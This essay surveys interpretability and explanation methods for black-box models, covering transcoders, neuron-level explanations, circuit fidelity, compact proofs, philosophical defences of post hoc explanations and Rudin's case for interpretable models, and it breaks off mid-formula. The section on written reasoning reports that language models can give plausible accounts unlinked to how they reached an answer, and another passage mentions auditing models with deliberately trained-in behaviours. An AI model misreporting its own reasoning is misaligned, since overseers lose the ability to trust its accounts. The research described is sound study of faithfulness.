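To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns at their original values, and at each layer they add an error term for the part of the MLP's output that the features miss. If the output is 10 and the features account for 8, the error term is 2. The local model matches the original exactly only because of these error terms, and nobody knows what they represent. In one representative example, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt through features, and the other 39% started in error terms. The full diagram is also too large to read, and cutting its features and other nodes to a tenth typically loses another 20% of the behaviour it explains.

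An exact match on one prompt also doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same internal change to both, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They also give an example of how the two could differ. When a separate transcoder for each layer is used to explain the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", features for Copenhagen and Denmark activate each other in turn over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges these steps into features in the first layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that the penalty for active features can reward this kind of merging. The transcoder replaces a chain of steps with several single steps that give the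 same output, so its explanation is accurate about the output but not about the steps that led to it.

### Reading the neurons directly

In 2026, several teams went back to building explanations from neurons. Neurons are the network's own parts, so no second network has to imitate them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons need not be larger than those built from learned features.

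Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) gave a reason to distrust many learned features in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were near copies of single neurons. The alignment between a transcoder's response to small input changes and the MLP's was about 0.3 with all features, about the same with only the neuron-like ones, and 0.05 with only the rest. Keeping only the MLP's strongest neurons, with a small learned correction, reproduced the language model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it copied the MLP's output less accurately. Part of what a transcoder learns therefore makes it a closer copy of the MLP without mattering to the model's behaviour.

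The interpretability company Goodfire published the most optimistic figures. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

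These figures measure something different from the 50% match, so they don't show that the error has almost disappeared. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's model also has an expert that is always on, which the team left untouched. With that expert included, the model needs 12% to 18% of its active neurons, depending on the selection method. The reply also reports results for 23 models under the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is more descriptions than anyone could read to understand one word of output.

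Explaining a model through its own neurons avoids the error that comes from imitating the model, but a shortened explanation has two other sources of error, the weak activations it omits and its descriptions of the neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the first essay in the Goodfire series, Cammarata estimates that in one model about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting positive and negative activations separately), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the numbers depend on where one draws the line between jobs.

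Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the word "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John", so a reader relying on it would miss what the neuron does.

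### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation of internal parts would be most useful if it predicted what a network does in new situations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small two-layer networks on 200,000 sequences of brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. They were always right on patterns of opening and closing that they had seen in training, and almost always right on new patterns. When brackets were nested more than ten deep, they were right about 75% of the time.

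The team then simplified the second layer's attention. This layer selects an earlier bracket by comparing lists of numbers that describe each position. Using singular value decomposition, a standard way to compress data, the team kept only the few combinations of these numbers that varied most over 1,000 training sequences. With four combinations, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original in nearly 100% of cases with familiar patterns. On new patterns the two often differed, and the original was still almost always right. An analyst who had checked the simplified network only on familiar patterns would have wrongly predicted that the original would fail on new ones.

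A different simplification, which made the layer use only the position with the highest score, had the opposite fault. It matched the original network on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so an analyst relying on it would have trusted the network too much there.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on the programming language Java, then simplified one attention head (a unit that looks for one kind of information) at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals consistently less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data, than on Java. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For these predictions, simplifying one head cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61%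 on one of the other languages. The gap was small for predicting spaces and keywords, and Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap.

One likely cause is that compression keeps whatever varies most in familiar data. In the bracket networks, this included whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which is often enough to find the right bracket in simple sequences. The finer details the network needs for harder sequences vary less, so compression drops them. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but only with the kinds of variation somebody thought to include.

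### Explanations that miss the network's mistakes

Later work found large errors even on familiar inputs. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested circuits, which are small sets of internal parts that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. In their main example, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "Katie and Vanessa went to the park, and Vanessa gave a bone to". The right answer is "Katie". One published circuit for this task consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. To test it, the team replaced the outputs of the other heads with their averages and checked whether the model still chose the same name. They did the same for three circuits that automated methods had found:

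| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The model made only 884 errors in 100,000 sentences, so those cases hardly affect the published circuit's average agreement with the model, which is about 98.8%. Predicting that the model always picks the right name would match its output 99.1% of the time, but would explain nothing about how the model picks the name.

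The rarity of errors is at most part of the cause. On a set of science questions that another model got wrong 38% of the time, a small circuit matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Some of the gap on such questions arises because models err more often on close decisions, which a small change can reverse. The gap for the sentences about names remained after the team accounted for this. One circuit for a programming task matched errors slightly better than correct answers, but only about two thirds of either.

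Most of the errors that the published circuit failed to reproduce depended on parts of the model it had left out. Zhang and colleagues restored some of these parts, chosen for their effect on errors, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 points. Common measures of circuit quality may not improve with such additions. According to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), standard faithfulness scores can be higher for the circuit that behaves less like the model on new examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a circuit search method that has a mathematical guarantee of stability, and reports that these circuits also work better on unfamiliar data.

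### What a guarantee costs

Researchers can also accept that an explanation is incomplete and calculate how much the missing part could lower the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for one-layer networks that output the largest of several numbers. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy on a given set of inputs.

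The simplest such proof is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers, which requires no explanation of how the network works. If the input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. If researchers know that the network finds the largest number and copies it, they can write a shorter proof. They could check only the 2,080 possible pairs of largest and second-largest number and assume the worst about everything else. If the network would still give the right answer, they can count every input with that pair as correct. If not, they have to count all of those inputs as wrong, even if the network gets most of them right.

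An invented example shows the exchange rate between length and accuracy. Suppose that the copying gives the right answer a lead of 5 points, and that the explanation leaves out ten small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.6 points. If all combinations of signs are equally common, the network fails only when all ten effects go against it, which happens on one input in 1,024. A proof can keep track of the sign of some effects and assume that the others subtract:

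| Effects tracked | Combinations to check | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 32 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% |

The shortest proof guarantees nothing about the accuracy of a network that is almost always right. Each further effect the proof accounts for halves the gap between the guaranteed accuracy and 100%, but doubles the work. Gross and colleagues call leftover errors of this kind "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle. They suggest that future proofs could estimate what typically happens instead of assuming the worst case, though this would give up certainty.

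This method answers Rudin's objection that people can't know whether an explanation is wrong, because the guarantee already allows for everything the explanation leaves out. People can also use it to compare explanations. If an explanation misses an important mechanism, the proof has to allow for the worst case in more of the model's behavior, so a proof of the same length guarantees lower accuracy. But the guarantee covers only average accuracy, so a small group could still get mostly wrong answers. Gross and colleagues have demonstrated the method only on toy networks without MLPs, and even there they could not shorten one part of the proof much.

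### A language model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out readable reasoning before they answer, but this text may not describe what produced the answer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that such text can give a plausible reason with no link to the computation behind the answer. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining several shortcuts, such as one that estimates the size of the sum and another that looks up the last digit of 6 + 9. If the model said it had carried the one, as taught in school, its arithmetic would be correct but its account of how it got the answer would be false. Written reasoning can still affect the answer, because the model reads its own earlier text as it continues. Researchers can test written reasoning by changing a step and checking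 whether the answer changes, or by adding a hint to the question and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. Each test covers only one influence, so a model that passes may still leave out others.

### Testing reasons by changing the network

Researchers who can see inside a network can test a stated reason by changing the part of the network that supposedly implements it. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski found features that seemed responsible for addition in one model. Removing those features' contribution reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. An analyst who only compares outputs can't run this kind of test, which can distinguish two models that reach the same answers by different steps.

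Zhang and colleagues used interventions to explain individual mistakes. They took 137 errors that only their larger circuit reproduced, and replaced the information it drew from the object in the sentence, such as "bone", with that from "snack". In 107 cases the circuit then gave the right name. The object should not affect who receives it, so this is a fault in the model that the original circuit did not reproduce. Interventions can also help with faults that nobody has described in advance. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that examining neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

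Such tests need a comparison. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many interpretability methods, including some that use interventions, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A result is more convincing if the same change to randomly chosen parts has much less effect. Zhang and colleagues ran this check and found that circuits with random additions of a similar kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

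A successful intervention shows that a part of the network matters, but it doesn't rule out that parts left out of the explanation matter too. Zhang and colleagues could find what was missing because they could generate 100,000 sentences, each with a known right answer. If a hospital's model erred as rarely as GPT-2 did on this task, testing an explanation on 500 past patients would give the hospital only four or five errors to check. The explanation could fail on all of them and still have 99% fidelity.

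## Can an inaccurate explanation still give understanding?

An inaccurate explanation can give understanding if its errors don't affect what the reader wants to know and the reader knows roughly where those errors are. Scientists often use such explanations, and philosophers who defend post hoc explanations compare them to scientific models, concluding that an explanation can be useful even if parts of it are wrong. It is harder to establish whether the errors in current explanations of black-box models are harmless in this way.

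### Deliberate falsehoods in science

The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T (R is a constant). Physicists derive it by assuming that gas particles don't interact. Real particles do, but the law still shows why halving the volume at a constant temperature doubles the pressure: the particles hit the walls twice as often. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions have little effect, so leaving them out makes the main factors easier to see.

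Philosophers call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealization. Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* gives the example of a subway map, which changes the distances between stations and the paths of the tunnels but must show the right lines, stations and connections. Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A map can be true enough for a passenger but not for an engineer who has to dig near a tunnel.

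### Fleisher's defence

Some critics say that post hoc explanations are only rationalizations, plausible stories made up after the fact. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, quote one group of critics who call the resulting understanding "ersatz". The philosopher Will Fleisher answered this "rationalization objection" in 2022, after setting it out as an argument:

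1. A post hoc explanation is a model that computes something different from the black box.
2. Its outputs don't always match the black box's outputs.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't give much understanding.
4. So post hoc explanations probably don't give much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. Fleisher argues that people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns, and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing changes another, and it can have exceptions. Understanding also comes in degrees. For example, an applicant might learn that a lender's model rejected her application because of her debts, and be able to work out that smaller debts would have changed the result. She would then understand part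 of the decision, even if she couldn't reproduce the calculation.

Fleisher argues that idealizations help people understand complex systems in three ways, and that LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case, does the same:

- They make a model simple enough to follow. LIME replaces a huge calculation with a short sum.
- They mark what makes no difference. Physicists set the interactions between gas particles to zero, and LIME gives most features a weight of zero.
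- They isolate one pattern among many. To explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, biologists use a model of two bats that repeatedly choose whether to share. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which removes the effects of chance and shows that sharing can pay off in the long run. LIME isolates the effects of small changes to a case by giving little weight to large ones.

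These similarities show that an inaccurate explanation can give understanding, but not that any particular one does. A LIME explanation can be simple and still give a weight of zero to the feature that decided the case. Fleisher therefore counts the similarities as evidence only when the explanation also predicts the black box's outputs well. Fleisher also concedes that successful uses may be rare so far, partly because LIME and SHAP often identify different features as important. The defence therefore supports further research on these methods without giving a bank or a hospital a reason to trust the ones it has.

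Fleisher also sets a stricter standard for the reasons institutions owe the people they affect. If a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low, but the decision depended on something else, the lender has not given her the explanation she is owed, no matter how much she feels she has learned.

### Sullivan's test

In *SIDEs*, the philosopher Sullivan (2024) agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is not the problem, but argues that the leading explanation methods commonly fail as idealizations. She contrasts the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, RIVM treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. A nature reserve 8 kilometres from both a motorway and a farm would have seemed to get nitrogen only from the farm. RIVM later removed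 the simplification, which had overstated the farms' share of the pollution.

Both models contain falsehoods, but the nitrogen model's falsehood changed the answer to the question people were using it to settle. Sullivan's test comes from a theory called minimalist idealization, which allows people to leave out or distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. Sullivan suggests several ways to check this for an explanation E of a black box B:

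- **Map:** B(x) = E(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** B gives the same decision after someone removes any of the features that E treats as irrelevant.
- **Probability:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some chosen threshold.

The map rule is too strict unless it is restricted to a limited range of inputs. No explanation simpler than the black box can match it on every input, and the gas law would fail a similar test because it is inaccurate at high pressure. Elimination is closer to the idea behind the theory. It is very similar to the test for a sufficient reason (features that alone guarantee the decision).

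As evidence of failure, Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best explanation method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. Sullivan thinks that even 80% may be too low for users who want the actual reason for a decision, though a probable reason can be enough for a developer looking for bugs. Sullivan also cites experiments in which researchers built models whose most important feature did not show up in LIME and SHAP explanations. But Sullivan did not know of any experiment that tested elimination directly or measured how often it fails, so the finding that failure is common is a judgement based on related evidence.

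Mathematical results about the Shapley values that SHAP uses provide more direct evidence. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some models and inputs, a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of inputs.

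A small invented model shows how this can happen. It gives every applicant with a guarantor a 20% risk of default. Without a guarantor, the risk is 25% for tenants and 5% for homeowners. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average predictions for a tenant with a guarantor are:

| Facts known about the applicant | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5% |
| Has a guarantor | 20% |
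| Is a tenant | 22.5% |
| Both | 20% |

The guarantor adds 2.5 points if that fact comes first and subtracts 2.5 if it comes second, so its average share is zero. Being a tenant adds 5 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is 2.5. SHAP therefore attributes the whole difference from the average to the tenancy. Yet the guarantor alone determines this applicant's 20% risk, and buying a home would not change it. The shares correctly describe how the average changes as facts become known, but someone who read them as the reasons for the score would wrongly conclude that the tenancy determined it. The proofs show that such cases exist, but they don't establish how often these occur in practice.

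### One omitted factor, two results

Whether an omission is harmless depends on the model. Suppose a lender's black box starts every applicant at a 10% risk of default and adds 45 percentage points if their debts exceed half their income. The lender denies the loan if the risk is 50% or more. The black box also uses whether the applicant has moved in the past year, but the explanation mentions only debt.

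First suppose that a recent move raises anyone's risk by 2 percentage points. The possible risks are 10%, 12%, 55% and 57%, so a move never changes a decision. The explanation gives a slightly wrong risk for everyone who has moved, but it correctly predicts every decision and identifies the only factor that affects those decisions. It satisfies Sullivan's elimination rule, and its error is as harmless as the gas law's at low pressure.

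Now suppose that a recent move adds 2 points for most people but 42 points for applicants under 25. Of 1,000 applicants, 30 are under 25 and have recently moved:

| Young applicants who have moved | Explanation | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with low debts | 10%, approve | 52%, deny |
| 10 with high debts | 55%, deny | 97%, deny |

The explanation still predicts 98% of all decisions correctly, but only a third of the decisions about this group. It omits the factor that decided the cases of the 20 with low debts, so for them it fails the test in the same way as the nitrogen model.

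The explanation passes the elimination rule for the ten applicants with high debts, because the debts alone were enough for a denial. But the debts were not the only sufficient reason, so if these applicants pay them off and apply again, their risk will be 52% and the lender will still turn them down.

### Explaining a decision and giving advice

Sullivan also finds failures in counterfactual explanations. An explanation of this kind might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings. Supporters of these explanations point out that they can't be false about the black box, because they come from running it on the changed case. But someone still has to choose which of many possible changes to mention, and Sullivan treats that choice as an idealization too.

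A change that would alter the model's decision may still be poor advice. If the applicant pays off the debt from her savings, she meets one condition but moves further from the other. Good advice has to account for how one change in the applicant's life affects another, but a survey that Sullivan cites found that most methods don't aim to do this.

Good advice can also leave out the main reason for a decision. If a model rejected a loan applicant mainly because of race or sex, a list of things the applicant could change would not include that reason. Sullivan accepts this omission if the lender presents the list as advice and makes clear that it does not explain the decision.

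Sullivan considers using LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together as one remedy, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. Each explanation could then be less complete. But someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and several at once can confuse people. Sullivan therefore suspects this would mainly suit engineers who audit models.

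### Two defences that depend on the user

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends inaccurate explanations as long as people acknowledge the limits within which the explanations are true. Oh calls this "bounded factivity". Users need to know where and how the explanation differs from the model, which Oh, following the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, calls "awareness of departure".

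Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained neural networks on images of pancreas tissue. Researchers have traditionally focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the explanations suggested that the best network relied more on two other types of cell and on nerve structures. The explanations also led the team to measure the distance between clusters of hormone-producing cells and nearby fat cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, the team found that this distance was significantly shorter in people with diabetes.

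In this study, the explanations only had to suggest something worth measuring, and the measurements could have proved them wrong. A loan officer or a judge usually has no comparable way to test an explanation before making a decision. Oh limits the defence to scientific research with models that researchers can access, and leaves turning its bounds into measurable criteria to future work.

Hatherley and colleagues defend the use of explanations in medicine, and put more weight on whether they help. They cite a study in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the black box came with maps of the important areas than without them. The maps made radiologists more likely to follow the black box when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.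 Hatherley and colleagues also suggest telling doctors how reliable a system is, what its weaknesses are and which unusual cases it is known to handle badly.

This evidence supports using explanations where someone has measured the benefit. It does not show that the explanations are accurate, since even a misleading map could help a radiologist by prompting a second look. The benefit also may not carry over to other settings. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge studies in which explanations made people rely too heavily on a system or perform worse than they did without explanations.

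They add that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that a good justification need not be the actual reason. But one of their own examples shows how such a justification can mislead the person who receives it. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but really fears that the change would affect the manager's own job. Lack of money would be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money would not change the manager's mind. The ten young applicants with high debts would be in a similar position if they acted on the lender's explanation.

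### Why the gas law is easier to trust

Physicists know where the gas law fails, whereas users of an explanation often have no idea where it does. Sullivan says that the law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it idealizes. They can also calculate its error, using a longer equation that for one mole of gas is

PV = RT · (1 + B/V + C/V² + …)

where B and C are numbers that physicists measure for each gas at each temperature. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, B is about −0.12 litres. When one mole fills 25 litres, the B term lowers the pressure by about half a percent. When the same gas fills only half a litre, it lowers the pressure by almost a quarter.

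*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) made this objection before Fleisher and Sullivan wrote. The paper accepts that surrogates resemble scientific models and that experts can use them to answer "what if" questions. But it argues that to trust a surrogate, people need to know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain, and that researchers had generally avoided working this out. It borrows a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse between features of a model that match the real system, features that don't, and features that nobody has checked. Physicists have checked the important features of the gas law, but almost none of the features of a new black-box explanation have been checked.

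Páez accepts this condition and requires surrogates to be "absolutely transparent about their limitations". A lender can disclose only the limitations it has found, and nobody can list all of them for a complex model.

### The best answer for the defenders

The gas law was also published without a list of its limits, which people learned by experiment. Robert Boyle published the simpler law relating pressure and volume in the 1660s, and people spent two centuries using it and finding where it failed before Johannes van der Waals published his equation for gases that depart from it in 1873. Fleisher makes a similar point about science in general. Scientists can't check their models of the climate or of bat evolution against a complete description of the real thing, so they judge them largely by how well they predict. A black box is much easier to experiment on than a gas, because a computer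 can quickly run it on thousands of chosen cases.

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, turn this into a procedure for finding where an explanation of one case holds:

1. Choose a minimum fidelity, such as 0.75, where the fidelity for a case x is 1 − |B(x) − E(x)|.
2. Draw a box around the case by letting every input rise or fall by up to some amount w.
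3. Run the black box and the explanation on many cases inside the box.
4. If all of them meet the minimum, try a larger box. If any of them fails, try a smaller one.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, report the largest box that passed.

The box shows users where they can apply the explanation, which is what Oh and Mittelstadt and colleagues ask for. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on home-equity credit applications with 23 inputs. One applicant's LIME explanation often held for others in the same box, so the researchers could cover the data with about a tenth as many explanations and less than a fifth of the usual number of queries.

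The method would easily expose the problem with the young movers, because only two facts define them. If a box covers ages 20 to 40 and includes both movers and non-movers, an eighth of it consists of movers under 25, and 100 random cases would almost certainly include some. Like other random checks, the method could easily miss a more narrowly defined group. Dhurandhar and colleagues' guarantees depend on how much of the box has low fidelity, which they have to estimate from the cases they have already tested.

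The boxes can also be too small or too loosely defined to be useful. A minimum fidelity of 0.75 allows the explanation to be wrong by 25 percentage points, too much for a lender who has to distinguish a 45% risk from a 55% one. In one test, the black box added up its inputs near the case being explained, and the explanation gave each input only three quarters of its true weight. The errors add up across inputs, so with d inputs the largest acceptable w is 1/d, which falls from 1 with one input to 0.01 with 100. The search can also overshoot. With ten inputs, one version's average w was 0.117 after up to 10,000 queries per box, when the correct value was 0.1.

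The comparison with physics is also weaker because a black box's output can jump when one input changes slightly, so two successful checks don't guarantee that the explanation holds between them. The gas law's error usually changes gradually with pressure, so physicists can measure it at a few pressures and estimate it for those in between. The defenders' answer is therefore strongest for models with few inputs and smooth outputs, and for explanations that come with a tested range. The comparison with the gas law doesn't support an explanation with no stated range, even if its average fidelity is high.

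### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model may not show how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that neither accuracy nor faithfulness measures whether the way a model reaches its predictions matches the causes of what happens.

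Explanations of neural networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. These markers helped only because the images of infected and healthy people came from different sources. Testing at other hospitals revealed the problem, because the networks lost about half their performance there. But if sick patients everywhere lay in a different position from healthy ones, a network could rely on their position and still pass every such test. To detect this, researchers would need a case that doesn't occur naturally, such as an image edited to show the disease in a patient positioned like a healthy one. They could design that test only if they already knew something about the disease that they hadn't learned from the model or its explanation.

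This limit applies to interpretable models too. Anyone can follow a rule list that predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, but the list doesn't show whether young men commit more crimes or whether the police watch them more closely.

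## Can an interpretable model do the job as well?

An interpretable model can often predict as well or nearly as well as a black box when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age, blood pressure and prior arrests. It is less clear whether interpretable models can match the newest black boxes, and interpretable models for images and text still contain large parts that nobody can follow. This matters for Rudin's argument because a court or hospital that gives up a black box needs a replacement.

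### What Rudin claims

Rudin claims that for structured data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones. The complex models include neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The simple models include logistic regression and rule lists. The claim assumes that analysts have cleaned the data and turned them into useful features. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes decision might need a complete black box, but had not come across such a decision while working on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

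Rudin and Carlson go further, saying that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even in place of a deep neural network. Neither claim comes from a systematic survey, so neither shows how often an interpretable model performs worse. This matters because Rudin proposes that the law rule out black boxes only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

Rudin gives the example of a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organizers told entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead entered an additive model, which is a sum of one-variable curves, and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes on these data.

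Another example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets and cable records dating back to the 1890s. When the data stayed the same, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin concludes that interpretability can increase accuracy. But a team can also train a black box on the corrected data, so the example supports using interpretable models during development more strongly than using them in the final system.

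### The CORELS list and COMPAS

Rudin's main example is the short rule list that the CORELS algorithm produced from the Broward County records. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested such lists on 6,907 people, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. They split the records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. In about seven of the ten runs, CORELS produced Rudin's three rules with one small change, or a close variant. The list predicts a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 (not 21 to 23, as in Rudin's version) with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For the comparison, the team counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge:

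| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS | 66.5% | 1.8 points |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | 1.9 points |
| Always predict no new charge | about 54% | – |

The half-point difference is too small to show that either method is better. The test also simplifies COMPAS by treating a 5 and a 10 as the same prediction, while a judge sees the difference. COMPAS had scored everyone before the outcomes were known, whereas CORELS was trained on the outcomes of other people in the same county, so its three rules might do worse in another state.

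The team also ran eight standard algorithms on the same records, including random forests, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. This result supports Rudin's claim more directly, because those algorithms could learn from the local outcomes too. But they received only yes-or-no features such as "aged 26 to 45". A random forest given each person's exact age might have found patterns that these age bands hide.

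CORELS also had racial disparities similar to those of COMPAS. Both methods wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black defendants than for white defendants, although the CORELS list does not use race. Even when the team offered race as a feature, none of the best lists included it. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history may explain the disparity, since black defendants in these records were younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Anyone can check this explanation against the rules, but the disparity remains. Both methods were also wrong about a third of the people they assessed.

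### How CORELS finds the best list

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005, so each rule had to prevent errors in at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people out of 6,217.

The algorithm had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These can form almost 25 billion different lists of five conditions. CORELS avoids checking them all with a method called branch and bound:

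1. Start with an empty list and add one condition at a time.
2. For each unfinished list, count the errors its rules already make. Later rules can't correct these, because the first rule that applies to a person decides the prediction.
3. Add λ for each rule so far. No longer list that begins this way can have a lower total.
4. If this total is at least as high as the score of the best complete list found so far, discard the unfinished list and every list that begins with it.
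5. Stop when there are no unfinished lists left.

Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of the cases, which gives it a score of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. An unfinished list with two rules that already misclassifies 34.5% can't score below 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, so CORELS can discard it without checking any of its extensions.

Another shortcut uses people with identical features but different outcomes. If 60 out of 100 such people faced a new charge, any rule list must be wrong about at least 40 of them, and so must any black box that predicts yes or no from the same features. A more complex model can't remove errors caused by information missing from the records.

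According to Rudin, CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute and proved that no better list existed. The proof covers only the training data and lists made from the available conditions, so it does not show that a different kind of model would do worse on new people.

Building a points score requires a similar search, this time for whole-number weights for each feature. Rudin describes a doctor who spent months trying to build one by adding, removing and rounding variables by hand. A newer algorithm, RiskSLIM, can find an optimal or nearly optimal score in minutes if there are not too many variables. Building a good interpretable model still takes more computation and expertise than fitting a standard black box, and many organizations have nobody trained to do it.

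### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models. When many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Researchers call this collection of models the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. For a class F of possible models, it is

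{ f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ }

where θ is the loss of accuracy that people will accept. If the best model is wrong in 33% of cases and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong in at most 34%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the set.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, first work out an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If a share r of the complex models is good enough, the chance that m randomly chosen models include at least one good one is about

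1 − (1 − r)^m

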